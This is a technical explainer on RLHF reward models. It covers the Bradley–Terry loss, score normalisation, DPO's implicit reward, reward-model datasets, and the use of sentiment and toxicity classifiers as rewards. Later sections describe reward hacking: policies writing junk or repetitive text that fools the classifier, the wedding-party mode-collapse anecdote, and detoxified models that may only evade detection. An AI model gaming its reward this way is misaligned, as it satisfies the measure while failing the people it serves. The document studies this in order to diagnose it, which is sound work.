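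*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on score differences, and treats the Bradley–Terry model as an approximation to how people judge, not a claim that their values are a single number. Under the model, if A beats B 77% of the time and B beats C 77% of the time, A must beat C 92% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that human preferences aren't always transitive. When labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the network minimizes its loss by giving all three the same score, which yields a loss of 0.69 per pair, the same as guessing.

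### Why scores have no fixed zero

Add any amount $c(x)$ to the score of every response to a prompt, and the loss stays the same:

$$\big(r(x,y_c)+c(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_r)+c(x)\big)=r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)$$

Scores of 7.1 and 5.9 fit the example pair exactly as well as 2.1 and 0.9. A rejected response to one prompt can therefore outscore a chosen response to another, and a score of 5.9 means little without other scores for the same prompt.

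The overall level of the scores does vary between trained models. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained their 2.8-billion-parameter reward model with four random seeds. Validation accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points across seeds, but the average score had a standard deviation of 2.4. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the final reward model's scores on one benchmark ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. Someone filtering training data with such a model can keep the best of ten responses to each prompt, but can't sensibly keep everything above a fixed score.

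Reinforcement learning is less sensitive to the offset. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so a constant added to every reward for a prompt cancels when the probabilities are normalized. RLOO and GRPO subtract the offset automatically because they compare responses to the same prompt. A PPO critic has to learn it, and until it does, every response to a prompt with a high offset looks better than expected. The offset also makes a fixed score, such as the −1 for a missing end token, a harsher penalty on some prompts than on others.

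Comparing responses to different prompts is one way to put their rewards on a common scale. In simulated experiments where an existing reward model labelled the comparisons, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that cross-prompt comparisons trained better reward models than comparisons within a prompt. They helped most when the responses to each prompt were very similar. It is unclear whether people could make these judgements reliably, since they would have to decide, for example, whether a good poem is better than a mediocre answer to a tax question.

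The loss depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling both scores in the example raises the difference to 2.4 and cuts the loss to 0.09. Once the network ranks its training pairs correctly, further training can keep lowering the loss just by scaling up the scores, which is one reason to stop training early.

### Building one in a small codebase

A small program usually starts from the SFT model, removes the layer that scores every possible next token, and adds a linear layer with one output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* still describes this as the standard design in October 2026. In pseudocode, the forward pass and the loss take four lines:

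```python
# 2B sequences: B chosen responses, then B rejected, each after its prompt
hidden = trunk(tokens)                         # (2B, L, d)
last   = real_token_mask.sum(dim=1) - 1        # (2B,)
score  = head(hidden[arange(2 * B), last])     # (2B,)
loss   = -logsigmoid(score[:B] - score[B:]).mean()
```

Lambert's example code also finds the last token by counting real tokens, which works only when the padding is on the right. If a three-token prompt is padded to five on the left and followed by a four-token response, the count is 7, so the code reads position 6, but the last token is at position 8. PPO programs pad prompts on the left for generation, so a reward model moved into one may need to find the last token differently.

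OpenAI's code draws the reward head's starting weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the size of the hidden state. This standard deviation is 0.036 for the smallest GPT-2. Hugging Face notes that Stiennon and colleagues' paper leaves out the square root, which would make that model's starting weights about 28 times smaller.

#### Why only the last score counts

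The head returns a number at every position, but the loss includes only the last one. The earlier numbers are by-products of training the last one, and the network computes them without access to the rest of the response. In the earlier example of a summary that scored 0.65 at its end token, the first four tokens ("Been with GF") scored between −5.85 and −4.47. These low scores don't mean the summary started badly. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that scores before the end token were almost always negative for every policy and reward model they examined.

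#### One epoch

Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward models for a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting a small number of labels (about 5,000 for the style tasks). One pass is still usual. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues made one pass through 92,858 comparisons in batches of 64, or about 1,450 updates.

For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them, so a single pass over the pairs uses each response eight times. Lambert explains that shuffling those pairs into the dataset made the reward model overfit, and OpenAI therefore put all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses.

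#### Normalising the scores

Because training leaves the level of the scores arbitrary, programs usually adjust it before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's 2019 code applies a gain and a bias:

$$r'=g\,r+b,\qquad g=\frac{\sigma_{\text{target}}}{\sigma_{\text{data}}},\qquad b=\mu_{\text{target}}-g\,\mu_{\text{data}}$$

Before and after training the reward model, the program measures the mean $\mu_{\text{data}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{data}}$ of its scores on responses sampled from the original language model. It sets the target mean to 0 and the target standard deviation to 1. If the sampled responses have a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, then $g=0.5$ and $b=-0.25$, and the scores of 2.1 and 0.9 become 0.8 and 0.2.

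The gap has halved, so the Bradley–Terry formula now gives 65% instead of 77%. The change also affects the policy in the same way as doubling β. In exchange, a given β has roughly the same effect with every reward model, which matters when the program retrains the reward model during the run, as OpenAI's did for summarisation.

The later summarisation work only shifts the scores so that human-written reference summaries average zero. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues scored every reference summary in the SFT dataset and used the mean to set the head's bias. If the references average 1.5, the example scores become 0.6 and −0.6, and the probability is still 77%. Neither method removes the separate offset for each prompt, because both apply the same constants to every prompt.

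### Size, base model and data

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues reported accuracies of 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% for models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, so the second increase in size raised accuracy by about half as much as the first.

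Later results suggest that poor data can cancel much of the benefit of a larger model. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives scores on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can tell correct responses from subtly wrong ones. Three models with 8, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same 80,000 pairs, scored 64.7, 66.9 and 67.6. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on a much larger and cleaner dataset scored 74.4. The base model also matters. On the cleaner dataset, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.8 and one built on Qwen3 8B scored 82.6, a larger gap than the one between the 0.6- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.

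### Ties and strength of preference

The basic loss cannot record that two responses are equally good. The labellers for HelpSteer2-Preference had no tie option either, because Wang, Bukharin and colleagues wanted to discourage neutral answers. Labellers picked one of six strengths, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, or rejected both. Most pairs had at least three labellers. The researchers kept the three closest answers, dropped the 10% of tasks where even those were far apart, and averaged the rest. They also dropped the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero.

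This filtering raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.49 (moderate) to 0.88 (strong). Much of the dataset's apparent consensus comes from discarding disagreement, so the reward model does not learn which responses people find equally good. A program could instead keep the ties and count each as half a choice for each response, so that the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

Labels of strength allow two simple changes to the loss. With a strength $m$ of 1, 2 or 3, they are

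$$L_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m),\qquad L_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

For the pair with $\Delta=1.2$ and a strong preference of $m=3$, the margin loss is 1.95 and the scaled loss is 0.79. Training with the margin loss keeps widening the score difference until it is well above 3, and the difference no longer translates directly into a probability. The scaled loss has the same effect as including the pair three times.

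On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 test comparisons, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model scored 91.5 with either the plain loss or the margin, and 92.7 with scaling. Meta used a margin for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared several 27-billion-parameter models from one family, and none of the versions with a modified loss beat the original on average. The plain loss is a sensible default for a small codebase. If the labels include preference strengths, scaling is worth using because it adds only one multiplication.

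### Ratings and separate qualities

A reward model can also learn to predict ratings of single responses by minimising the squared error. HelpSteer2 allows an unusually fair comparison of the two approaches, because people both rated its responses from 0 to 4 and compared them in pairs. A model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, about the same as the 92.7 for a model trained on the pairwise comparisons with the scaled Bradley–Terry loss.

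Ratings and pairwise preferences contain different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, people consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Training on ratings and then on pairs raised the score to 93.7. Turning ratings into pairs by subtracting them worked poorly in the researchers' early experiments, perhaps because people judge differently when they see one response at a time.

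Ratings also set the zero point of the reward scale. A predicted 4 means "perfectly helpful" for any prompt, so the same threshold can be used for all of them. However, labellers have to use the scale consistently, and the difficulty of doing this led Ziegler and colleagues to use comparisons instead.

HelpSteer2's labellers rated correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity as well as helpfulness. A model that predicted all five scored 92.4, slightly below the one that predicted helpfulness alone. ArmoRM, an open reward model, predicts 19 separate scores, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). Separate scores make it easier to see why a response did well, and a developer can change the weight of each score without retraining the network. But PPO needs a single number, so someone has to decide how to weigh verbosity against correctness. When labellers compare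 responses instead, they make that trade-off implicitly.

### Scores for each step or token

For problems with a right answer, an outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution is correct. Its training data need no pairs. Each solution has a label $z$ of 1 or 0, and in the usual version every token $t$ contributes a loss of

$$-z\log p_t-(1-z)\log(1-p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted probability, at that token, that the final answer is right. Unlike an ordinary reward model's outputs, these numbers mean something at every position, because each has a training target.

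A process reward model instead learns from a label at the end of each reasoning step, typically "correct", "neutral" or "incorrect". If a solution contains an arithmetic mistake in its second step and another in its third that cancels the first, so that the final answer is right, the outcome labels are 1 throughout, while the process labels mark both mistakes. Someone has to supply the process labels, and the text has to divide into steps that can be right or wrong, which is true of a proof but mostly not of a film review.

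An outcome reward model is built much like a critic, with a small head that outputs one number per token, but it learns from a fixed set of labelled solutions. A critic learns from the current policy's responses and has to adapt as the policy changes. Lambert notes that some papers use "outcome reward model" for a Bradley–Terry model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, so the loss function is a more reliable way than the name to tell which kind of model a paper means.

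### How DPO does without a reward model

DPO relies on the fact that a constant for each prompt doesn't matter. The optimal policy has the form $\pi^*=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which no program can compute. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, which leaves only a log-ratio $\ell$ for each response:

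$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_c-\ell_r)\big),\qquad \ell_i=\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$$

The DPO program trains the policy directly on the comparisons, and the policy also serves as a reward model. Its implicit reward for a response is β times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, so computing it takes one pass through each model. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models, includes two DPO models on this basis.

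Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested whether DPO's implicit reward is as good as an explicit one. They trained DPO models on the same comparisons as the reward models, in the same order and with the same learning rate, with β set to 0.05. The DPO models had lower validation accuracy at all three model sizes and with all four seeds.

They suspect three causes. The first is that the explicit loss applies only to the end token, while DPO's depends on every token in the response. The second is that only DPO's loss contains β. The third is that DPO has to change the policy a great deal to give the chosen response a clearly higher score. For the example's score difference of 1.2 at β = 0.05, the two log-ratios have to differ by 24. If each response has 30 tokens and the change is shared equally, the average chosen token has to become about 1.5 times as likely as before, and the average rejected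 token about two-thirds as likely. A linear head can produce the same difference with a small change in its weights.

The researchers didn't test these explanations separately, and they didn't tune the learning rate or β for DPO, so better settings might narrow the gap. They also saw the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses generally fall during training. The loss can drop while the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the likelihood of the rejected response falls faster.

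Even if DPO's implicit reward is less accurate than an explicit reward model, DPO doesn't necessarily train a worse policy. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that scored 55.7 on Arena Hard, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4 Turbo. After training, the best DPO version scored 52.9, PPO 58.6 and RLOO 85.0. But the reward model used for PPO and RLOO was also trained on the helpfulness ratings, which DPO never used, so the comparison somewhat favours the explicit reward.

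### Strong open reward models and their data

The leading open reward models of 2025 changed the data more than the design. The table includes three from 2024 for comparison.

| Reward model | Parameters | Training pairs | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (2024) | 8 and 27 billion | 80,000 | Existing public datasets, labelled by people or language models |
| INF-ORM (2024) | 70 billion | 80,000 | The Skywork pairs, with strengths added by GPT-4o |
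| InternLM2-7B-Reward (2024) | 7 billion | 2.4 million | People and language models |
| HelpSteer3 models (2025) | 70 billion | Up to 40,000 | Three to five people per pair |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | 0.6 to 8 billion | 26 million | People, language models and earlier reward models |

For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia paid more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions to compare responses from 17 language models. Those who judged science questions had relevant degrees, and those who judged code had worked as software engineers. Annotators could search the internet but couldn't use language models. Nvidia trained the reward models with the scaled loss and left out pairs whose average preference rounded to zero.

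Liu and colleagues collected 40 million existing pairs from more than 40 public sources and focused on cleaning them. People checked a small set under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final judgement themselves. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt.

The process ran for eight rounds to find the reward model's weak spots. For each human-checked pair, the program fetched up to eight similar unchecked ones. If the reward model gave the right choice a probability $p$ above 0.5, the program fetched $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up. If the model was wrong, it fetched all eight. For the example pair at 0.77, it would fetch two. Human checking stopped after about a million pairs. The program then kept new pairs that the best reward model agreed with and sent the rest to language models to judge.

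Adding 12 million uncleaned pairs didn't beat the reward model the researchers had started with. In a test of the first round, cleaning by language models alone added 0.1 points to the benchmark average. The benefit of human checking depended heavily on how people worked:

| What the labellers had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
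| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search, language models and the full protocol | 74.2 |

Quick human judgements were therefore only slightly more useful than a language model's, and most of the gain came from giving people the means to check. "Human preference" is also a loose description of what Skywork-Reward-V2 learned, because most of its 26 million labels are older choices, many made by language models, that later models accepted or corrected using a small amount of careful human work.

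## Using an existing classifier as the reward

Many small codebases take the reward from a classifier trained for another purpose instead of collecting comparisons. The classifier is usually DistilBERT, a compact text-processing model, fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones on IMDB, a dataset of 50,000 labelled examples. Hugging Face's *distilbert-imdb*, the classifier's model card, gives an accuracy of 92.8% after one pass through the training data, but its section on intended uses and limitations is blank.

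Hugging Face's *Sentiment Tuning Examples* use this classifier, and trlX has a similar example. Small projects copy this setup. One of them, Hugging Face's *ppo gpt2 imdb*, runs on TRL 0.11.4, released just before the library dropped the trainer that accepted any score as the reward.

Using an existing classifier as the reward requires no new labels, and DistilBERT can score a batch of short texts in a fraction of the time GPT-2 needs to write them. The results are also easy to check, because anyone can read ten film reviews and tell whether they have become more positive.

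Such a run tests the RLHF training code without any human feedback on the policy's own outputs. The human judgements behind the score are about reviews that other people wrote, not GPT-2's continuations. The run can still help find bugs. Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, a report on an early TRL sentiment run, mentions that PPO had exploited quirks in the text-generation code, and that plots of the log-probabilities helped to investigate them.

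### From tokens to a score

GPT-2 and DistilBERT have different vocabularies, so a token number from one means nothing to the other. The reward function therefore turns the policy's tokens back into text and tokenises that text again for the classifier:

```python
def sentiment_reward(tokens):                  # (B, Q+T)
    texts = gpt2_tokenizer.batch_decode(tokens, skip_special_tokens=True)
    batch = bert_tokenizer(texts, padding=True, truncation=True)
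    with no_grad():
        logits = classifier(batch)             # (B, 2): negative, positive
    return logits[:, 1]                        # (B,)
```

The classifier returns one raw number, called a logit, for each class, and the reward function keeps the logit for the desired class. Gradients can't pass from the classifier back to the language model through the generated text, but PPO needs only the score.

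The index in the last line is easy to get wrong. The wanted class comes second in the film example but first in TRL's toxicity example, described below. Copying the line from the film example into the toxicity program would train the policy to produce toxic text.

The function above scores the prompt and the response together. Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, TRL's original notebook, does the same. A prompt that begins "This dreadful" therefore lowers the score of every continuation, and the critic has to learn to account for this. Scoring only the response avoids the problem, but a response like "to watch with my family" is hard to classify without the prompt.

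This version of DistilBERT also ignores capitalization. If the policy starts writing in capitals, the KL penalty may change, but the reward won't.

### Probability or log-odds

A program can use the classifier's output in several ways. The softmax function turns the two logits, $z_+$ and $z_-$, into a probability $p$ that the text is positive. The log-odds are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=z_+-z_-$$

Hugging Face's notebook shows the logits for two short texts, from which the other columns follow:

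| Text | Negative logit | Positive logit | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "this movie was really bad!!" | 2.34 | −2.73 | −5.06 | 0.006 |
| "this movie was really good!!" | −2.29 | 2.56 | 4.85 | 0.992 |

The notebook uses the positive logit as the reward. This is roughly half the log-odds here, because the two logits are nearly negatives of each other, so switching to the log-odds has about the same effect as halving β. However, the logits aren't guaranteed to be symmetric. Adding 3 to both changes neither the probability nor the log-odds, but it raises the notebook's reward by 3. The log-odds are therefore the safer choice, and they take only one subtraction to compute.

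Probability and log-odds rank responses identically, but they space them very differently:

| Probability | Log-odds | Rise in probability | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.2 | – | – |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.09 | 2.4 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.009 | 2.3 |

The probability flattens near 1. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only a tenth as much reward as going from 0.90 to 0.99, so even a small KL penalty can outweigh the gain. If the reward is the log-odds instead, the two steps add almost the same amount, and the reward has no upper limit.

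The formula for the optimal policy shows what this does to training. With log-odds as the reward, it becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A third option is $\log p$, which gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,p^{1/\beta}$. At β = 1, this is the distribution that results from sampling responses from the reference model and keeping each one with probability $p$, which is a reasonable definition of "GPT-2, but positive".

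Suppose that half the reference model's responses are sincere positive reviews, which the classifier scores at 0.95. Almost all the rest are negative reviews, which score 0.05. One response in a thousand is junk that happens to fool the classifier, with a score of 0.999. (These numbers are invented.) Training to the optimum would give these shares:

| Reward | β | Sincere positive | Negative | Junk |
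|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | – | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| $\log p$ | 1 | 94.8% | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| Probability | 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Log-odds | 1 | 90.3% | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| Log-odds | 0.5 | 15.3% | 0.0% | 84.7% |

When the reward is the log-odds, halving β turns a mostly sincere policy into one that mostly writes junk, but when the reward is the probability, β would have to fall below about 0.008 before junk outnumbered sincere reviews. The flat top of the probability is therefore a protection as well as a weakness, since it stops rewarding extra confidence where that confidence is the weakest evidence of quality.

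Normalising the rewards, as GRPO does to compute advantages, removes much of this protection because a difference of 0.003 near the top of the range can then count as much as a large one.

Just below 1, FP16 numbers are about 0.0005 apart, so a classifier running in FP16 rounds any probability above roughly 0.9998 to 1. Computing the log-odds from that rounded probability gives infinity, so a program should subtract the logits instead.

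Log-odds are still useful when nearly every response sits at one end of the scale and the probabilities hardly differ. A simple compromise is to cap them at 4.6, for example, so that every response with a probability above about 0.99 gets the same reward.

### Classifiers as a stand-in for people

Researchers also use classifiers to study RLHF itself. A classifier can replace the human judge, label as many comparisons as the experiment needs, and then provide the gold reward, the score that researchers treat as the truth.

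Before involving any labellers, Ziegler and colleagues trained a small transformer to tell positive Amazon product reviews from negative ones and used its log-odds as the reward. The policy, the smallest GPT-2, continued excerpts from books, with a controller targeting a KL of 8.

In one version of the experiment, PPO used the classifier's score directly as the reward. In the others, PPO used only a reward model trained on simulated human choices. The simulated human always picked whichever of four continuations the classifier scored highest. The curves show the classifier's score during training, averaged over five seeds. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the policy scored nearly as well as with direct access. The learned reward sometimes made training faster early on.

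So learning a reward from choices loses little when the judge is perfectly consistent. Real labellers are less consistent, as their low agreement rates showed, so the result is a best case for reward models. The number of choices also isn't directly comparable to the 5,000 human labels that were enough for the style tasks, because the simulated experiment measured how many choices it takes to match a known reward, while the human one measured only whether people preferred the result.

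Because Ziegler and colleagues knew the true reward, they could also check how well PPO optimised it. They sampled many continuations from the original model and reweighted them by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate the best possible reward at each KL. After 2 million continuations, the length of their main runs, PPO was well short of that optimum, but more training closed most of the gap. If the target had been human preferences, they could not have told whether the shortfall came from the optimiser or the reward.

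#### The classifier against real labels

The same paper contains the most direct comparison between a classifier reward and human feedback. Labellers chose between continuations from a model trained with the review classifier as its reward and one trained on 5,000 human choices. For 77% of 1,024 book excerpts, at least two of the three labellers preferred the continuation from the model trained on human choices.

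The classifier was trained on product reviews, but the policy wrote fiction. The instructions also asked labellers to consider things a review classifier has little reason to detect: the moods of the characters and the narrator, and sexually explicit content, which was to be rated low even when its tone was positive.

The comparison somewhat favours the human-trained model, because its training labels came from the same labelling company and followed the same instructions as the final judgements. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous". But a project that wants to please a particular group of people faces the same choice between a few thousand labels from that group and a large set of labels for a related task, and here the few thousand labels did much better.

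#### A gold reward for comparing algorithms

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, used a sentiment classifier to compare algorithms. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on IMDB reviews and had it write four continuations for each of 25,000 openings of two to eight tokens. Each opening gave six pairs of continuations, for 150,000 pairs in total, and the researchers used the classifier to choose the better continuation in each pair. They then trained policies with several methods over 22 runs, measuring each policy's average classifier score and its KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps.

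DPO reached the highest score at every level of KL. It beat both PPO with a reward model trained on the same pairs and PPO with direct access to the classifier. The second version of PPO used no learned reward, so its lower scores must be due to the optimiser or its settings. All the runs used the same short, simple task, so the result is weak evidence about which method would win with a real reward model.

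The researchers first tried the smaller default models but found the text poor and the rewards "somewhat inaccurate". They switched to a classifier based on RoBERTa-large, which is considerably bigger than DistilBERT. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) reused that classifier as its ground truth, so it didn't need the language-model judge it used on its other tasks.

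### What happens in small film-review runs

TRL's notebook starts from a GPT-2 already fine-tuned on IMDB and gives it the first few tokens of a real review. It then trains on about 20,000 short continuations, a hundredth of the number in Ziegler and colleagues' main runs, which takes around two hours on one V100 GPU. For a sample of 16 prompts, the positive logit changed as follows:

| | Before | After |
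|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| Median | −0.55 | 2.48 |

After training, the mean was well below the median, so some continuations were still clearly negative. Hugging Face notes that the KL had probably not reached its target. A run this short is enough to show that the loop works, but it ends before the policy has had much chance to exploit the classifier.

#### Where the change happens

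EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, published a walkthrough that trains GPT-2 in the opposite direction and then looks inside it. The reward was the probability that a review was negative. (The text describes the classifier as a version of GPT-2, but the code loads the usual DistilBERT.)

For the next token after "This movie was really", the policy's logit for "bad" minus its logit for "good" was −0.09 before training and 2.02 afterwards. "Bad" therefore went from slightly less likely than "good" to about 7.5 times as likely.

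trlX trains only the top two layers by default, and the two models were identical up to that point. To find out which parts mattered, the author copied activations from the trained model into the original. Copying the output of just two attention heads, both in the first of the trained layers, was enough to make the original model favour "bad".

This test clearly shows that training against a classifier changes the policy's output, but it covers only one prompt and one pair of words. A policy could pass the same test by writing "bad" after every opening, even if the rest of the review made no sense.

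#### Reviews full of "awful" and "terrible"

The 2025 GPT-2 program discussed earlier also trained the model to write negative reviews. Its reward was DistilBERT's probability that the text was negative, normalised within each batch. Before this training, the model wrote mostly positive text, so its average reward was about 0.2.

When the developer lowered β from 1.0 to 0.75 and then 0.5, the reward rose much faster. The run at 0.5 met its stopping rule, based on an average reward of 0.92, after 90 rounds, and one at 0.75 did so after 147. The highest-scoring reviews had probabilities of 0.996 and 0.997. They repeatedly called the film "awful", "terrible" and "bad" and gave hardly any reasons. One review from a longer run at 0.75 called the film horrible, then said "I love it", and still scored 0.974.

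A review from the run at β = 1.0 complained that the film felt rushed. The developer considered it more authentic than the high-scoring reviews, but it scored only 0.835. The classifier had learned to measure how certain the sentiment is, not how good the review is. The word "terrible" is strong evidence that a review is negative, and using it five times is stronger evidence. Calling a film rushed is weaker evidence, because the film might have other merits.

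These runs don't isolate the effect of β. The runs with weaker penalties also used a clipping range of 0.3 instead of 0.2, which allowed larger policy updates, and the developer selected the examples by their scores. The run at β = 1.0 also produced a repetitive review, which scored 0.996. Still, the formula for the optimal policy predicts the direction of the effect, and normalising the rewards would have removed the upper limit that a probability normally has.

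Tighter gradient clipping and lower learning rates later gave more natural text with similar scores. The developer also tried adding terms for coherence and variety to the reward, but the policy didn't learn, and the reward stayed between 0.15 and 0.2. It is hard to add coherence to a sentiment reward without obscuring the sentiment signal.

### The wedding parties

The best-known story about a sentiment reward comes from *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture. Its author heard the story from Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. OpenAI researchers had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward for positive sentiment, and its text ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. The text usually moved there plausibly, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

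A likely explanation is that the reward source was more confident about weddings than about other happy events. If so, a wedding was the highest-scoring continuation of every story. The reward is computed for one response at a time, so it doesn't drop when the previous thousand stories also ended at a wedding. Only the KL penalty favours variety, and here it was evidently too weak.

The story is second-hand, and *Mysteries of mode collapse* introduces it as "something like this". The account doesn't specify whether the reward came from an existing classifier or from a model trained on human choices. The researchers tried only prompts from fiction, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI didn't look into it further.

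The wedding story is also weak evidence about RLHF in general. Most of the post is about repetitive output from text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, and a correction at the top says that this model was probably not trained with RLHF. It was trained by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples. A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found the effect stronger in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF. The wedding story is better read as an example of what one narrow reward does without enough restraint.

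### Reducing toxicity

Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* applies the method to a more practical goal, making a model's output less toxic. The reward comes from a RoBERTa classifier that separates hate speech from neutral text. Ordinary prompts produce very little toxic text (GPT-2's average toxicity score was 0.016), so the researchers kept only prompts with a toxicity score above 0.3 to give PPO enough toxic text to learn from.

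They tried the probability of "neutral", the log of the toxicity score and the raw logit for "neutral". Training was smoothest with the raw logit, which fits the arithmetic above. Most responses are already clearly neutral, so their probabilities lie on the flat part of the curve.

They tested three models on toxic prompts from a different dataset, with 400 examples and 30 new tokens for each:

| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Reduction |
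|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.163 | 0.115 | 29% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.188 | 0.092 | 51% |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.170 | 0.151 | 11% |

Individual scores vary widely, with standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.32. If we treat the before and after samples as independent, the difference for GPT-J is smaller than its standard error of about 0.02, so it could easily be chance. The drop for the 2.7-billion-parameter model is about five standard errors. Hugging Face suggests larger minibatches and fewer frozen layers for the biggest model.

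All of these scores are automatic, and no person checked whether the text had become less offensive or only harder for the RoBERTa classifier to detect as toxic. The evaluation used the toxicity metric from Hugging Face's `evaluate` library. If that metric ran with its default model, the same classifier supplied both the reward and the evaluation scores. In that case, the new prompts test whether the policy's behaviour carries over to other text, but can't reveal errors in the classifier.

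### When a classifier is a sound choice

A classifier works well as a reward when it was trained to detect the property the designer wants and the policy's text stays similar to the classifier's training data. A sentiment classifier comes close to meeting the first condition when the goal is positive film reviews. It doesn't when the goal is helpful or well-written text, because being accurate on sentiment doesn't make it sensitive to either quality.

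The second condition may not hold even for film reviews. DistilBERT was trained on whole reviews, while TRL's notebook scores fragments of at most 22 tokens, including the prompt, so the classifier's 92.8% accuracy on whole reviews may not carry over. The classifier also has only two classes, so it has to give a positive or negative score even to a fragment with no opinion in it, such as "This movie was filmed in". This may partly explain the inaccurate rewards that led the DPO researchers to use a larger classifier.

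A classifier trained on single sentences might suit short responses better. DeepInfra's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2* describes one that is 91.3% accurate on SST-2, a set of sentences and phrases from film reviews. None of the experiments above compared the two as rewards.

Training then makes the mismatch worse. The policy moves towards whatever scores highest, including text that no reviewer would write and that the classifier was never trained on. Without a KL penalty, Ziegler and colleagues' policy continued a love story with fragments such as "easily easily easily!", which their classifier evidently scored as very positive. A reward model trained on comparisons has the same weakness, which a later section measures. But it can learn from new labels on the policy's latest outputs, whereas a ready-made classifier stays the same unless somebody retrains it.

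The policy also picks up the classifier's biases. Toxicity classifiers can rate a text as more toxic because it mentions a particular social group, and a policy trained against such a score can reduce its measured toxicity by avoiding any mention of that group. Hugging Face acknowledges consistent reports of bias in these classifiers and of less diverse text after toxicity training. It recommends comparing fairness and diversity before using a detoxified model, though its own example doesn't include that comparison.

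For a small codebase, the simplest safeguard is to label about a hundred of the policy's responses by hand before training and another hundred afterwards, without looking at the classifier's scores. If the classifier agrees with the labels much less often the second time, the policy is now producing text that the classifier can't judge reliably. Scoring the same responses with a second classifier, trained on different data, is quicker but less reliable, because two sentiment models may well both give too much weight to the word "terrible".

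## Rewards from rules and from language-model judges

A program can measure some qualities of a response without a trained network. It can check whether a mathematics answer equals the known one, run code against tests or count words. For qualities that are hard to write as rules, it can prompt a general-purpose language model to judge the response. Both methods produce one number per response, so the rest of the training loop stays the same.

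### Rules as ordinary functions

TRL's PPO trainer now takes only a network as its reward model, but its GRPO trainer accepts any Python function. The trainer passes the function a batch of prompts and responses, along with any other columns in the dataset, such as the correct answers. The function returns a list with one number per response. This one, adapted from an example by Hugging Face, checks an answer that the model has put inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`:

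```python
def exact_answer(completions, ground_truth, **kwargs):
    rewards = []
    for text, truth in zip(completions, ground_truth):
        box = re.search(r"\\boxed\{(.*?)\}", text)
        answer = box.group(1) if box else ""
        rewards.append(float(answer == truth))
    return rewards
```

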